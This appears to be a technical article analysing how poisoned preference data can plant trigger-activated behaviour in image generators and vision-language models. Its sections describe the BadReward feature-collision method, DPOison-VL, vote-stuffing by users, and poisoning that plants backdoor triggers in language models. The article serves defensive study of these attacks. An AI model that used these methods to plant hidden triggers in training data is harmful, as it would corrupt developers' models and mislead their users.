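# Defending image-generator RLHF against poisoned preference data

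## How do human choices between images steer an image generator?

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture. Developers usually train one in three stages. Pretraining on very large collections of captioned images teaches the network about objects, styles and words in general. Supervised fine-tuning on a much smaller, hand-picked set makes its pictures look better and match the prompt more closely. In the last stage, people compare generated images, and the developers adjust the network to produce more of what people chose. This stage is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method image researchers adopted from work on language models.

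The people who supply and judge those images are often crowd workers or members of the public, which gives attackers a chance to tamper with the data. In an attack called BadReward, described in *The Alignment Illusion*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) mixed a small share of altered image pairs into a preference dataset. They built the pairs so that honest annotators would label them the way the attacker wanted. The generator they tuned on this dataset then added an unrequested feature when the prompt contained a certain phrase. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open model from Stability AI, the share of images for "fruit" prompts that contained strawberries rose from 6.25% to 96.88%.

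### One preference pair

An image generator starts each picture from random noise, so running the prompt "a bowl of fruit on a kitchen table" twice gives two different images. An annotator compares them and picks the left one because the banana in the right one has melted into the table. This adds one preference pair to the dataset, consisting of the prompt, the chosen image and the rejected image, but not the annotator's reason for the choice.

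The public dataset Pick-a-Pic consists of such records. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (*Pick-a-Pic*, 2023) logged them from a web app where users wrote their own prompts, and trained on 583,747 examples, including ties, from 37,523 prompts. Other developers ask annotators to rank or score several images, then derive pairs from the results. For the reward model ImageReward, Xu, Liu and colleagues (*ImageReward*, 2023) had annotators rank four to nine images per prompt and got 136,892 pairs from 8,878 prompts. According to the *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025), Meituan's annotators scored six candidate images from 1 to 5. The team discarded images that scored 3 and paired high scorers with low scorers.

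People often disagree about which of two images is better. Two ImageReward annotators agreed on 65.3% of pairs on average. In the Pick-a-Pic study, human experts who tried to guess the original user's choice scored 68.0%, while random guessing scored 56.8%. Even a preference dataset with no poisoned data is therefore noisy, so an odd-looking choice is weak evidence of an attack.

### From choices to scores

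No developer can ask an annotator about every image that a generator makes during tuning. Many therefore train a second network, the reward model, to predict what the annotator would choose. It takes a prompt $p$ and an image $x$ and returns one number, $r(p,x)$. The training rule comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of contests in which the chance that one competitor beats another depends only on the difference between their strengths. Write $x_w$ for the chosen image and $x_l$ for the rejected one. The predicted probability of the annotator's choice is

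$$P(x_w \succ x_l) = \sigma\big(r(p,x_w) - r(p,x_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

and training reduces the negative logarithm of that probability, the ranking loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(p,x_w) - r(p,x_l)\big).$$

Suppose the reward model initially scores the chosen fruit bowl 0.2 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is −0.3, the predicted probability of the actual choice is 0.43, and the loss is 0.85. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the first score and lower the second. When the scores reach 1.1 and −0.4, the difference is 1.5, the probability is 0.82, and the loss is 0.20. The push on each score equals one minus the predicted probability, so it falls from 0.57 to 0.18. Pairs that the model ranks wrongly therefore change it much more than pairs it already ranks correctly.

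The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both leaves it unchanged. Scoring images on any property that separates the chosen from the rejected ones lowers the loss, whether or not the annotator had that property in mind.

Reward models usually build on networks such as CLIP and BLIP, which other researchers have already trained on captioned images, rather than working from raw pixels. The image encoder in such a network turns a picture into a list of numbers, called its features, and pictures with similar content get similar lists. In the simplest design, the developer freezes the encoder, so its weights never change, and trains only a small network that converts features into a score. The small network's only information about a picture is its features, so two pictures with the same features get the same score for a given prompt, however different they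 look to a person. Duan and colleagues exploited this in their attack on two reward models of this kind, one with a CLIP encoder and one with BLIP.

It is less clear how common the fully frozen design is. Duan and colleagues write that most reward models for image generators use "frozen or partially frozen" encoders, but "partially frozen" can describe very different designs. Xu and colleagues froze 70% of the layers in ImageReward's BLIP backbone because the model otherwise overfitted quickly. Kirstain and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP for their scorer, PickScore, and added no other network. The score is the inner product of the text and image features, multiplied by a learned constant. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) notes that HPSv2, another widely used scorer, is also a fine-tuned CLIP model.

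Large developers have since moved further from the frozen design. ByteDance used CLIP as the reward model for one version of its Seedream generator, then replaced it in the next with vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in words. These models have 1 billion to over 20 billion parameters, according to the *Seedream 3.0 Technical Report* (2025). The model receives an instruction phrased as a question, and the reward is the probability of the answer "Yes". Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, added a single linear layer to a 27-billion-parameter vision-language model and trained it with the Bradley–Terry loss on about 5 million human votes. They also varied the colours of the training images and added pixel noise to make the scores less sensitive to low-level image statistics.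 Results from a small network on frozen CLIP features may or may not carry over to a reward model like this.

### Two routes to the generator

On the first route the reward model stands in for the annotator. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has the generator make a group of images for one prompt, and the reward model scores each of them. Image $i$, with score $r_i$, then gets an advantage:

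$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

If four images of fruit bowls score 0.2, 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4, the mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.45, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The update makes the generator more likely to produce images like the last two and less likely to produce ones like the first two. The generator then draws a new group, and the cycle repeats. A cap limits the size of each update, and most versions add a penalty for drifting too far from the original generator. Because the formula divides by the standard deviation, even a slight but consistent bias in the scores can add up over many rounds.

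GRPO needs random variation to explore. Many recent generators use flow matching, which follows a fixed path from the starting noise to the finished picture, with no randomness along the way. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) solved this by replacing the fixed path with an equivalent random process that adds a little noise at each step.

Even without an attacker, the generator will learn to produce whatever the reward model overvalues. When Ban and colleagues tuned the generator FLUX.2-dev using only a preference reward, the reward kept rising while actual image quality levelled off and then got worse.

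The second route, direct preference optimization (DPO), does without a separate reward model and trains the generator on the pairs themselves. It keeps a frozen copy of the generator from before tuning, the reference, and treats the ratio between the two networks' probabilities for an image as the reward:

$$r(p,x) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x \mid p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x \mid p)}.$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the generator in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen copy, and $\beta$ is a constant that sets the scale. Substituting this expression into the ranking loss gives the DPO loss. An image counts as well rewarded if tuning has made it more probable.

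Diffusion and flow-matching generators do not readily yield such probabilities, so in practice developers use prediction errors in their place. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) sets out the version for Alibaba's flow-matching generator. Training mixes noise into the chosen and the rejected image, and both networks predict the direction that links noise and picture. Write $e_w$ and $e_l$ for the generator's squared errors on the two images, and add "ref" for the frozen copy's:

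$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(-\beta\big[(e_w - e_l) - (e_w^{\text{ref}} - e_l^{\text{ref}})\big]\Big).$$

At the start the two networks are identical, so the square bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose after some training the generator's errors are 0.30 on the chosen fruit bowl and 0.40 on the rejected one, while the frozen copy still has 0.35 on both. The bracket is now −0.10 and, with $\beta = 10$, the loss is 0.31. The generator has become better at making the chosen bowl than the rejected one.

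DPO takes less compute than GRPO. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) lists the drawbacks of using a reward model: every update needs freshly generated samples, several large models have to run side by side, and the generator can exploit flaws in the reward model. The methods also differ in how poisoned data affects the generator, which trains directly on the altered images under DPO but is influenced by them only through the reward model's scores under GRPO.

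In practice, developers combine these routes. Alibaba trained Qwen-Image with DPO at relatively large scale, then refined it with a smaller round of GRPO. *NextStep-1* (2025) used a reward model, ImageReward, to choose its DPO pairs. ImageReward scored 16 candidate images for each prompt, and each pair combined a random pick from the top 4 with one from the remaining 12. A corrupted reward model could therefore spoil DPO data, even though DPO itself doesn't use one.

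### The vocabulary of poisoning

Data poisoning is tampering with a model through its training data, without touching the network or the training code. In the attacks discussed here, a phrase in the prompt (the trigger) should make the generator add a particular feature (the target concept), while the generator should behave normally on all other prompts. Duan and colleagues chose triggers that ordinary users are likely to type and target concepts that the prompts do not mention. For example, they paired "CEO" with baldness, "traffic accident" with blood, and "old" with eyeglasses.

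The poison ratio is the share of preference pairs that are poisoned. Duan and colleagues used a ratio of 2% for most of their experiments. Their clean dataset held 44,900 pairs, so 2% is roughly 900 poisoned pairs.

Poisoning attacks also differ in whether they falsify labels. In a crude attack, the attacker submits a good image of a fruit bowl and a bad one, then marks the bad one as chosen. A reviewer who looks at the pair can see that the label looks wrong. In clean-label poisoning, every label is one that an honest annotator would give. The attacker submits two images, and other people judge them and choose the better one. They cannot see that the attacker has slightly altered the winner so that its features match those of a different image, one that shows the target concept. A check for wrong labels won't flag this pair.

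### Which developers use RLHF

An attack on RLHF matters only to the extent that developers use RLHF. Duan and colleagues surveyed 14 well-known image models released since mid-2023. They could not tell whether four of them used RLHF: Google's Imagen 4 and Gemini 3 Pro Image, Black Forest Labs' Flux.2 and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. Among the other ten, they found no disclosed use before May 2025, but every model with a public technical report since August 2025 used it: Qwen-Image, Seedream 4.0, HunyuanImage 3.0, Z-Image Turbo and LongCat-Image. For four of those five models, the developers named both DPO and a form of GRPO.

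The early half of that finding is an artifact of which models they picked. Stability AI had already reported DPO tuning of two Stable Diffusion 3 models in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024). In March 2025, ByteDance's *Seedream 2.0* described a full RLHF stage with three CLIP reward models for prompt alignment, aesthetics and rendered text. That system adjusted the generator directly to raise the reward models' scores, without using GRPO or DPO.

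The evidence for the later half is stronger. Alibaba kept RLHF for its next generator, according to the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), and the survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) also lists Wan-Image and JoyAI-Image as tuned with GRPO variants. But all five models behind the "since August 2025" claim come from Chinese companies, and the four unclear cases are all Western. It is reasonable to guess that RLHF is now standard at Google or OpenAI, but the survey did not establish this. Outsiders can also add RLHF themselves. Ban and colleagues, at the evaluation company Arena and the University of California, Los Angeles, tuned FLUX.2-dev and raised its rating in blind user votes by 69 Elo points.

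Some of the 2026 work also replaces the textbook pipeline's pairwise comparisons with absolute scores, which affects how the data could be poisoned. In *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained one reward model on pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss and another on absolute scores from 1 to 5, using the same type of vision-language model and the same pool of images. They judged that the generator tuned on absolute scores made better pictures, with fewer artefacts, and used such scores for all their vision-language reward models. They supported this choice with example images but did not measure the difference. The finished system, tuned with GRPO, gained 78 Elo points in user votes. A few months later, Ban and colleagues also got good results using pairs, so the field has not settled on one format. With absolute scores, an attacker can't pair a poisoned image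 with a worse one to make it win. An honest rater could still give an altered picture a 5, and the reward model could then learn to favour its features, but Duan and colleagues tested their attack only on models trained with pairs.

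## How can a correctly labelled pair corrupt the reward?

A reward model with a frozen encoder learns from a picture's features, which an attacker can change without visibly changing the picture. Researchers call this a feature collision. The technique comes from 2018 work on image classifiers, years before developers tuned image generators on human preferences.

### Matching the features of another image

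Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, set out to make a classifier mislabel one particular photograph without changing that photograph or falsifying any label. Their method starts from two pictures. The target image $t$ is the one the classifier should get wrong, for example a photograph of a fish. The base image $b$ is an ordinary picture of something else, such as a dog. The attacker searches for an altered image $x$ whose features are as close as possible to those of the fish, while no colour value moves more than a small amount $\varepsilon$ away from the dog:

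$$\min_x \; \lVert f(x)-f(t)\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert x-b\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $f$ is the encoder, and the solution is the collided image. It still looks like a dog, so an honest annotator labels it "dog". The main experiments penalized large changes instead of setting a fixed limit, but both versions worked.

Such images can exist because an encoder discards most of the information in a picture. A common version of CLIP reduces about 150,000 colour values to 768 features. Changing one colour value by a few percent is hard to see and barely affects the features, but thousands of these changes in the right directions can alter them substantially.

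A classifier that trains on the collided dog has to label those features "dog". The real fish has nearly the same features, so it gets the same label. Shafahi and colleagues froze a pretrained network and trained only its last layer, on about 900 dogs, 900 fish and one collided image. They repeated this 1,099 times with a different target each time. The classifier got the target wrong every time, while its accuracy on the other test pictures fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average. As they note, this setting was unusually easy to attack, because the last layer had more weights than there were training images and could therefore fit every example.

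A single collided image no longer worked on a smaller network when all its layers were trained. Training changed the early layers until the collided frog's features were back among those of the other frogs, while the target airplane's features stayed among those of the airplanes. The attack needed 50 poisoned images, each with a faint overlay of the target, to succeed in about 60% of attempts. Feature collision exploits errors in one particular encoder, and further training of that encoder can correct them.

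### What the ranking loss learns from a collided image

To attack RLHF, the attacker puts the collided image into a preference pair. Take an imaginary encoder with only two features, picture quality and the target concept, which here is strawberries. The reward is linear, $r = w_q \cdot \text{quality} + w_c \cdot \text{concept}$. Three pictures of a fruit bowl have these features:

| Image | Quality | Concept |
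|---|---|---|
| Base image: a good picture, no strawberries | 1.0 | 0 |
| Inferior image: a poor picture, no strawberries | 0.4 | 0 |
| Collided image: looks like the base image | 0.95 | 0.8 |

For each pair, the ranking loss changes the weights in proportion to the difference between the two images' features $\phi$, multiplied by one minus the predicted probability $P$ of the annotator's choice:

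$$\Delta w \;\propto\; (1-P)\,\big(\phi(x_w)-\phi(x_l)\big).$$

When the base image beats the inferior one, the difference is (0.6, 0), so only the quality weight grows. When the collided image beats the inferior one, the difference is (0.55, 0.8), so the concept weight grows about 1.45 times as fast as the quality weight. The annotator chose the better picture for the same reason both times.

One might expect 2% of poisoned pairs to drown in the other 98%. They don't, because the clean pairs in this example never differ in the concept, so they exert no push on $w_c$ in either direction. Suppose annotators pick the better image in 65% of clean pairs, which is about how often ImageReward's annotators agreed with each other. Suppose they pick the collided image in 91.67% of poisoned pairs, the rate that Duan and colleagues found in a test with people. Training then settles where the predicted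 probabilities match these frequencies:

$$\sigma(0.6\,w_q)=0.65, \qquad \sigma(0.55\,w_q+0.8\,w_c)=0.9167.$$

The solution is $w_q \approx 1.03$ and $w_c \approx 2.29$. A good picture without strawberries now scores 1.03, and a poor picture with them, at (0.4, 0.8), scores 2.24.

The poison ratio does not appear in these two equations. It affects how fast the concept weight grows, but not its final value. In practice the ratio does matter, because training stops before the weight settles, often limits the size of the weights, and includes some clean pairs that happen to differ in strawberries. But a small share of poisoned pairs can still have a large effect when the rest of the data has little bearing on the concept.

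The example also leaves out the prompt. A real reward model uses features of both the prompt and the image, and because it is not linear, it can learn to favour strawberries for fruit prompts only. All the poisoned pairs have prompts that contain the trigger, so the poison is more concentrated among those prompts than in the dataset overall. If 1% of the prompts in Duan and colleagues' clean dataset mention fruit, there are about 450 clean fruit pairs against roughly 900 poisoned ones.

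### BadReward's results

Duan and colleagues attacked Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and SDXL, an older Stability AI generator, testing six combinations of trigger and target concept at a poison ratio of 2%. They made the poisoned images with two other generators, Flux.1 and Z-Image-Turbo, and paired each collided image with a visibly worse one. Each colour value in a collided image could change by at most 8 out of 255. The attack assumes that the attacker has the weights of the encoder whose features the image must match.

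With GRPO, the attacker matches features of the reward model's encoder. For DPO, Duan and colleagues matched features of the generator's own image encoder, which compresses each training image before the generator works on it. If a picture of a plain fruit bowl compresses to something close to a bowl of strawberries, DPO makes the generator more likely to produce strawberries.

One measure of the attack is the reward control rate, which is how often the reward model scores an image with the target concept above one without it on trigger prompts. A rate of 0.5 means no preference. For blood in traffic accidents, the rate was well below 0.5 in clean reward models and above 0.80 after poisoning. Duan and colleagues attribute the low initial rate to safety training in the encoders, though annotators who dislike gory pictures would produce the same result. In either case, poisoning reversed an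 existing preference as well as creating new ones.

The table gives the concept appearance rate, which is the percentage of images generated from trigger prompts that contain the target concept. Three AI models checked each image for the concept, and the majority decided.

| Trigger and target concept | SDXL, clean | SDXL, DPO | SDXL, GRPO | SD 3.5, clean | SD 3.5, DPO | SD 3.5, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
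| accident, blood | 3.13 | 51.56 | 60.94 | 4.69 | 40.63 | 92.58 |
| attractive, black skin | 2.34 | 87.50 | 52.38 | 1.56 | 87.50 | 67.58 |
| CEO, bald | 4.76 | 53.91 | 62.50 | 9.38 | 92.19 | 64.84 |
| fruit, strawberry | 9.38 | 78.91 | 85.94 | 6.25 | 96.88 | 89.84 |
| cat, anime style | 3.91 | 82.81 | 53.13 | 0.00 | 15.62 | 1.95 |
| old, eyeglasses | 26.56 | 96.88 | 84.38 | 7.81 | 92.19 | 87.50 |

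Every poisoned generator showed the concept in at least 40% of images, except for anime-style cats on Stable Diffusion 3.5. DPO gave a higher rate than GRPO in 8 of the 12 comparisons, so the attack evidently does not depend on GRPO's many rounds. Even a small bias can be enough under GRPO. The poisoned reward models favoured eyeglasses by a comparatively small margin, but eyeglasses appeared in 84% and 88% of the images.

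GRPO can only reinforce images that the generator makes, which would explain the failure on anime-style cats. The clean Stable Diffusion 3.5 model produced none in 256 images, and its cats stayed realistic even when the prompt asked for a flat anime style, so there was almost never anything to reinforce. By contrast, the clean rate for strawberries was 6.25%. With four images per group, as in these experiments, about 23% of groups would contain at least one image with strawberries from the start.

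DPO's weak result, 15.62%, may have more to do with how little of the style survived the disguise than with the same gap in the generator's abilities, which is the explanation Duan and colleagues suggest. They also ran two older attacks, Nightshade and B², which poison the captioned images used in supervised fine-tuning. These raised the rate of anime cats on the same generator to 52% and 63%, so the network could learn the style from images that openly showed it.

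BadReward beat the better of these two older attacks in 7 of 12 cases and tied in one, by Duan and colleagues' count, but that count uses whichever of DPO and GRPO did better in each case. With DPO and GRPO counted separately, BadReward won 8 of 24 and tied one. It also took effect more slowly. Under GRPO the target concepts' rates rose gradually, whereas in supervised fine-tuning every concept had passed its clean rate after the first 128 of 768 poisoned samples. BadReward's main advantage is that its images do not openly show the target concept.

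The tuned generators showed little sign of a problem on ordinary prompts, with two automatic measures of prompt alignment and appeal changing by no more than 0.6% on 1,920 prompts from the clean dataset. On trigger prompts, the same scores fell by 3% to 6%. Duan and colleagues also found that statistical detectors missed most of the poisoned pairs, and that safety filters on the finished images worked well only against blood.

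An earlier version of the study, from June 2025, used the older generators Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SD Turbo, 13,000 clean pairs and mostly a 3% poison ratio. It is now mainly of historical interest, but it compares disguised with undisguised poison. When the chosen images openly showed eyeglasses, SD Turbo added them to between 92% and 100% of pictures of old people, depending on which generator had made the poison. With collided images the range was 73% to 83%, so the disguise lowered the rate by 15 to 24 percentage points. Synonyms such as "elderly" also set off the behaviour, though the success rate was 7 to 22 points lower than with the original trigger.

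The earlier version hid its changes to the images less well. It used a penalty instead of a fixed pixel limit, and its reported signal-to-noise ratios imply a typical change of 10 to 15 steps out of 255 per colour value, while the current version's ratios imply about 4.

### What annotators chose

The attack depends on honest annotators choosing the collided image. Duan and colleagues tested this in a blind study with 120 pairs, 20 for each combination of trigger and concept, and three annotators per pair. The annotators preferred the collided image to the inferior one in 110 of the 120 pairs (91.67%). Individual annotators chose it less often, in 78% to 89% of pairs, so the 91.67% evidently comes from combining the three votes. In a dataset with one vote per pair, somewhat more of the poisoned pairs would fail.

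The study also tested an unaltered image that openly showed the target concept. Annotators preferred it to the inferior image in only 85 of 120 pairs (70.83%), plausibly because the prompt never asked for blood or a bald CEO, and some people count an unrequested feature as a fault.

This difference matters more than it may seem, because when annotators reject a poisoned image, training pushes the reward away from the attacker's concept. If each loss cancels one win, the collided images leave a net 100 wins out of 120 pairs, and the undisguised images leave only 50. An undisguised image has exactly the right features, so each of its wins may shift the reward more, but an attacker who cannot control the labels still has a good reason to disguise the concept.

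In a separate task, annotators looking for anything anomalous flagged one of the 120 collided images and none of the unaltered ones. The study was small, as Duan and colleagues acknowledge, and the attacker helps the collided image win by pairing it with a poor image. The results still support the claim that the labels are honest, but they are weaker evidence that trained reviewers who know what kind of alteration to look for would miss it.

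### A weaker result on vision-language models

Feature collision did much worse in a recent experiment on vision-language models. In *DPOison-VL*, Jian and Yang (2026) poisoned the preference data used to tune such models with DPO. In this data, people compare two written answers to a question about one image, rather than comparing images. One poisoned pair might contain a photograph of Joe Biden and the question "Who is this person?", with an answer naming Biden chosen over one naming Donald Trump. The label is correct, but the attacker has slightly altered the photograph. The attack is meant to make the trained model identify unaltered photographs of Trump as Biden.

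The photographs come from *Shadowcast* (2024), which describes an earlier attack on vision-language models. Jian and Yang added two tasks, in which the model should call red cars blue and red traffic lights green.

Jian and Yang's main method chooses the alteration, without trying to match features, so that a training step on the poisoned pair changes the model's weights in roughly the direction that makes the wrong answer more likely. They then keep the pairs with the largest predicted effect. For comparison, they tried plain feature collision, random noise, and genuine photographs of the target with the chosen and rejected answers swapped. The table gives the percentage of test images on which Qwen3-VL-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, gave the attacker's answer.

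| Training data | Trump called Biden (2% poison) | Red car called blue (5%) | Red light called green (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Random noise | 2.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Feature collision | 12.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Swapped answers | 83.8 | 64.0 | 98.5 |
| DPOison-VL | 79.8 | 66.5 | 98.0 |

DPOison-VL reached 98% with 2% poison, or about 250 pairs added to a clean set of 12,283. It did roughly as well as openly false labels. Feature collision was barely better than random noise on the two colour tasks. The alterations stayed within 8 steps out of 255, the limit Duan and colleagues used.

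The stronger method also worked on other models and a less clear-cut task. At 5% poison, Qwen3-VL-8B called 86% of red cars blue. At 2% poison, Qwen3-VL-2B gave misleading answers about how healthy junk food is for 97% of test images. Alterations computed for Qwen3-VL-2B also affected three other models, but less strongly, with success rates between 12.5% and 59%.

### Why does collision work in one case and hardly in the other?

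*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) compared several attacks on image classifiers under the same rules, again with a limit of 8 steps out of 255. On two standard image datasets, feature collision succeeded in 22% and 49% of trials when the attacker knew the frozen encoder. The rates fell to 7% and 2% when the victim used a different encoder, and to about 1% and 4% when the victim trained the whole network from scratch. Witches' Brew, which uses the same basic idea as DPOison-VL, succeeded in 26% and 32% of trials when the victim trained from scratch.

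Other work on classifiers fits this pattern. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes feature collision as well suited to models that start from a pretrained network, but brittle when the attacker does not know the victim's architecture. *MetaPoison* (2020) reports the first successful clean-label attack on deep networks trained from scratch. Its method estimates the poison's effect on training instead of matching features.

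This explains why the attack suits reward models with a known, frozen encoder. It does not fully explain why it fails on vision-language models, because their image encoders may have been frozen too. Jian and Yang trained small add-on matrices in layers whose names are typical of the language part of such a model, which suggests that the image encoder did not change, though they do not say so.

Their own brief explanation is that written answers have finer shades of meaning than class labels. But the choice between "the car is blue" and "the car is red" is about as coarse as a class label, and both DPOison-VL and swapped answers worked well on the same task.

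The swapped answers suggest a likelier cause. Suppose the image encoder was frozen and the collision was perfect. The language part would then receive the same input from an altered photograph of Biden as from a real photograph of Trump. Training it to answer "Biden" would have the same effect as swapping the answers on Trump's photograph, which worked 84% of the time. The collision attack worked only 12.5% of the time, so either the match was poor or the model learned to use whatever differences remained.

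In the June 2025 experiments on image generators, by contrast, collided images had at least about three-quarters of the effect of undisguised ones. The larger pixel changes probably helped, but BadReward still worked well after Duan and colleagues tightened the limit on them.

The reasons for a worse match in vision-language models are conjecture. A simple reward model uses one list of features for the whole picture, while a vision-language model typically passes on a separate list for each small patch, so the attacker must match far more numbers within the same limit on pixel changes. The trainable part is also much larger than the small network on top of CLIP and could detect small differences left after matching, much as the fully trained classifier in the *Poison Frogs* experiments separated the collided frog from the airplane.

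One goal may also be harder to achieve than the other. Little in the clean data conflicts with tuning a generator to add strawberries, while a vision-language model already tells red from blue reliably and has to unlearn this. The blood results are some evidence against this explanation, because the poison there overcame an opposite preference. Testing both kinds of model on the same collided images, first with the encoder frozen and then with it trainable, would help separate these explanations.

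Plain feature collision may do little to newer reward models built on vision-language models, but an attacker could try something closer to DPOison-VL, which Jian and Yang designed for this type of network. However, the models they attacked answered questions, and neither they nor Duan and colleagues attacked a vision-language model that scores images for a generator.

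## Who could insert such pairs, and can collection rules keep them out?

An attacker who wants to plant a collided image must get their own picture into the preference data and know which encoder it should fool. Voting on other people's pictures is not enough. Duan and colleagues describe the attacker as an ordinary crowdsourcing contributor who submits prompts and image pairs for other people to judge. They admit that access to the workforce is "a stated premise of our threat model, not a verifiable fact".

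Crowd workers usually vote on pictures that someone else supplies. Rapidata, the annotation company behind the clean dataset in the BadReward experiments, collected human judgements on images from Flux 2 Pro and 18 other generators. Duan and colleagues describe no step in that process that let an annotator add a picture. A customer of an annotation company is better placed to insert poisoned pairs, because the customer supplies the images and pays for honest votes.

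### Who controls the prompt, the images and the vote?

| Participant | Chooses the prompt | Supplies the images | Casts the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd worker for a developer that makes its own images | no | no | yes |
| User of an app like Pick-a-Pic | yes | no | yes |
| Contributor who submits pairs for others to judge | yes | yes | no |
| Company whose generator supplies candidate images | no | yes | no |
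| Publisher of a finished preference dataset | yes | yes | yes |
| Intruder who can alter stored files | no | yes | no |

The clean-label version of BadReward assumes that the attacker is the contributor described in the third row. Large developers' own pipelines give such a person little opportunity. For Qwen-Image-2.0-RL, Xu and colleagues wrote the prompts, took the images from a pool of current generators, and asked annotators only to judge the images. An annotator in that project could vote dishonestly but could not insert a collided image.

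A less obvious way to insert poisoned pairs is through the generators in such a pool. If another company owns one of them and runs it on its own servers, that company could return altered images whenever a prompt contains a chosen phrase. It could do the same in public arenas, where visitors type prompts and vote between images from unnamed models, even if every vote is honest. But the attacker would have to be a company willing to tamper with its own product, and its images would have to beat a competitor's rather than a deliberately poor alternative.

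An attacker can insert such pairs most easily through public datasets. Duan and colleagues assume that the developer gathers preference data from public internet sources, and Jian and Yang assume a developer who merges data from several sources, some of which accept outside contributions. An attacker who publishes a dataset also controls its labels, but clean labels still help because a developer may inspect the data before using it, and false labels are easier to notice.

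It is uncertain how often real developers are exposed to this. Both teams poisoned their own training runs, and neither documents an attack on a company's data. Exposure is also uncertain for text models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note that outside contractors often supply fine-tuning data and that attackers could infiltrate them, but that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than the feasibility of poisoning the public web.

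People who can only vote can also do harm. Suppose a Pick-a-Pic user repeatedly enters fruit prompts, and the app's generator adds strawberries to 6.25% of the images, as the clean Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium did. In about 12% of pairs, exactly one image will contain strawberries. By always choosing that image, the user could cast 900 votes for strawberries in about 7,700 pairs. The user doesn't need to alter any files or know anything about the encoder, and the votes aren't clearly false, since some people like strawberries. Duan and colleagues found that attacks in which the attacker sets the labels, which they call "label-controlled", also corrupt the reward model. Rules that keep out collided images don't stop these attacks.

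### Does the attacker need the exact encoder?

BadReward assumes that the attacker has the weights of the encoder the reward model uses, which is realistic when a developer builds on a public copy of CLIP or BLIP and leaves it frozen. Duan and colleagues point out that current systems use both open and proprietary networks, but this supports the assumption only for the open ones. The assumption is harder to justify for Alibaba's reward models, because Xu and colleagues don't say which of the "Qwen series" of vision-language models they started from, and fine-tuning then changed the weights.

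An attacker also has to guess whether the developer will use GRPO or DPO. An image that collides with another in CLIP's features may not collide with it in the features of the generator's encoder, so poison made for GRPO may have little effect under DPO. An attacker could try to match both encoders at once, but would have to stay within the same limit on pixel changes.

The best evidence on what happens when an attacker guesses the wrong model comes from vision-language models. Jian and Yang altered images to attack Qwen3-VL-2B, then trained three other models on them. The table shows how often each model then gave the attacker's answer, in percent.

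| Model trained on the poison | Trump called Biden | Red car called blue | Red light called green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 16.0 | 15.0 | 42.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 12.5 | 18.5 | 41.0 |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 20.5 | 15.5 | 59.0 |

When the team trained the same models on the same pairs with unaltered images, the attacker's answer appeared in at most 0.5% of tests, so the alterations caused nearly all of the effect. On the model the attack was designed for, the rates were 80%, 67% and 98%. The attack was therefore much weaker when the attacker didn't know the model, but it still worked. Using a model from another family gave no clear protection, since the poison worked about as well on the two InternVL models as on the larger Qwen model. The InternVL models tend to refuse to name people, which probably lowered their rates in the first column.

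These images came from DPOison-VL. Plain feature collision seems to transfer worse, judging by Schwarzschild and colleagues' tests on image classifiers. BadReward's main experiments don't show whether an image made for CLIP would also corrupt a reward model built on BLIP, because the attacker always has the right encoder.

### How many poisoned pairs are enough?

Most of the BadReward experiments used about 900 poisoned pairs. Duan and colleagues also tested poison ratios from 0.5% to 2.5% for strawberries, with the attacker setting the labels. The reward control rate rose steadily and came close to 1.0 at 2%. The clean dataset stayed the same size, so the number of poisoned pairs and their share rose together, and the experiment does not separate their effects. The difference matters greatly for large developers, because 2% of a dataset with 5 million votes is 100,000 pairs.

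In text models, the number of poisoned examples seems to matter more than their share of the training data. Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish follows a trigger phrase. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. With 100 documents, the attack did not work. When the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests after a trigger, success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

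This agrees with the simplified strawberry example, in which the poison ratio had no effect on the final reward. But the effect may be weaker in real preference data, because Souly and colleagues used triggers that hardly ever occur in clean data, while BadReward's triggers are ordinary words. A dataset ten times as large has about ten times as many clean fruit pairs, and in some of those a picture with strawberries loses. The attacker in Souly and colleagues' study could also put anything in the poisoned documents, which didn't have to look like honest work. A direct test would keep 900 collided images fixed and add more clean preference data.

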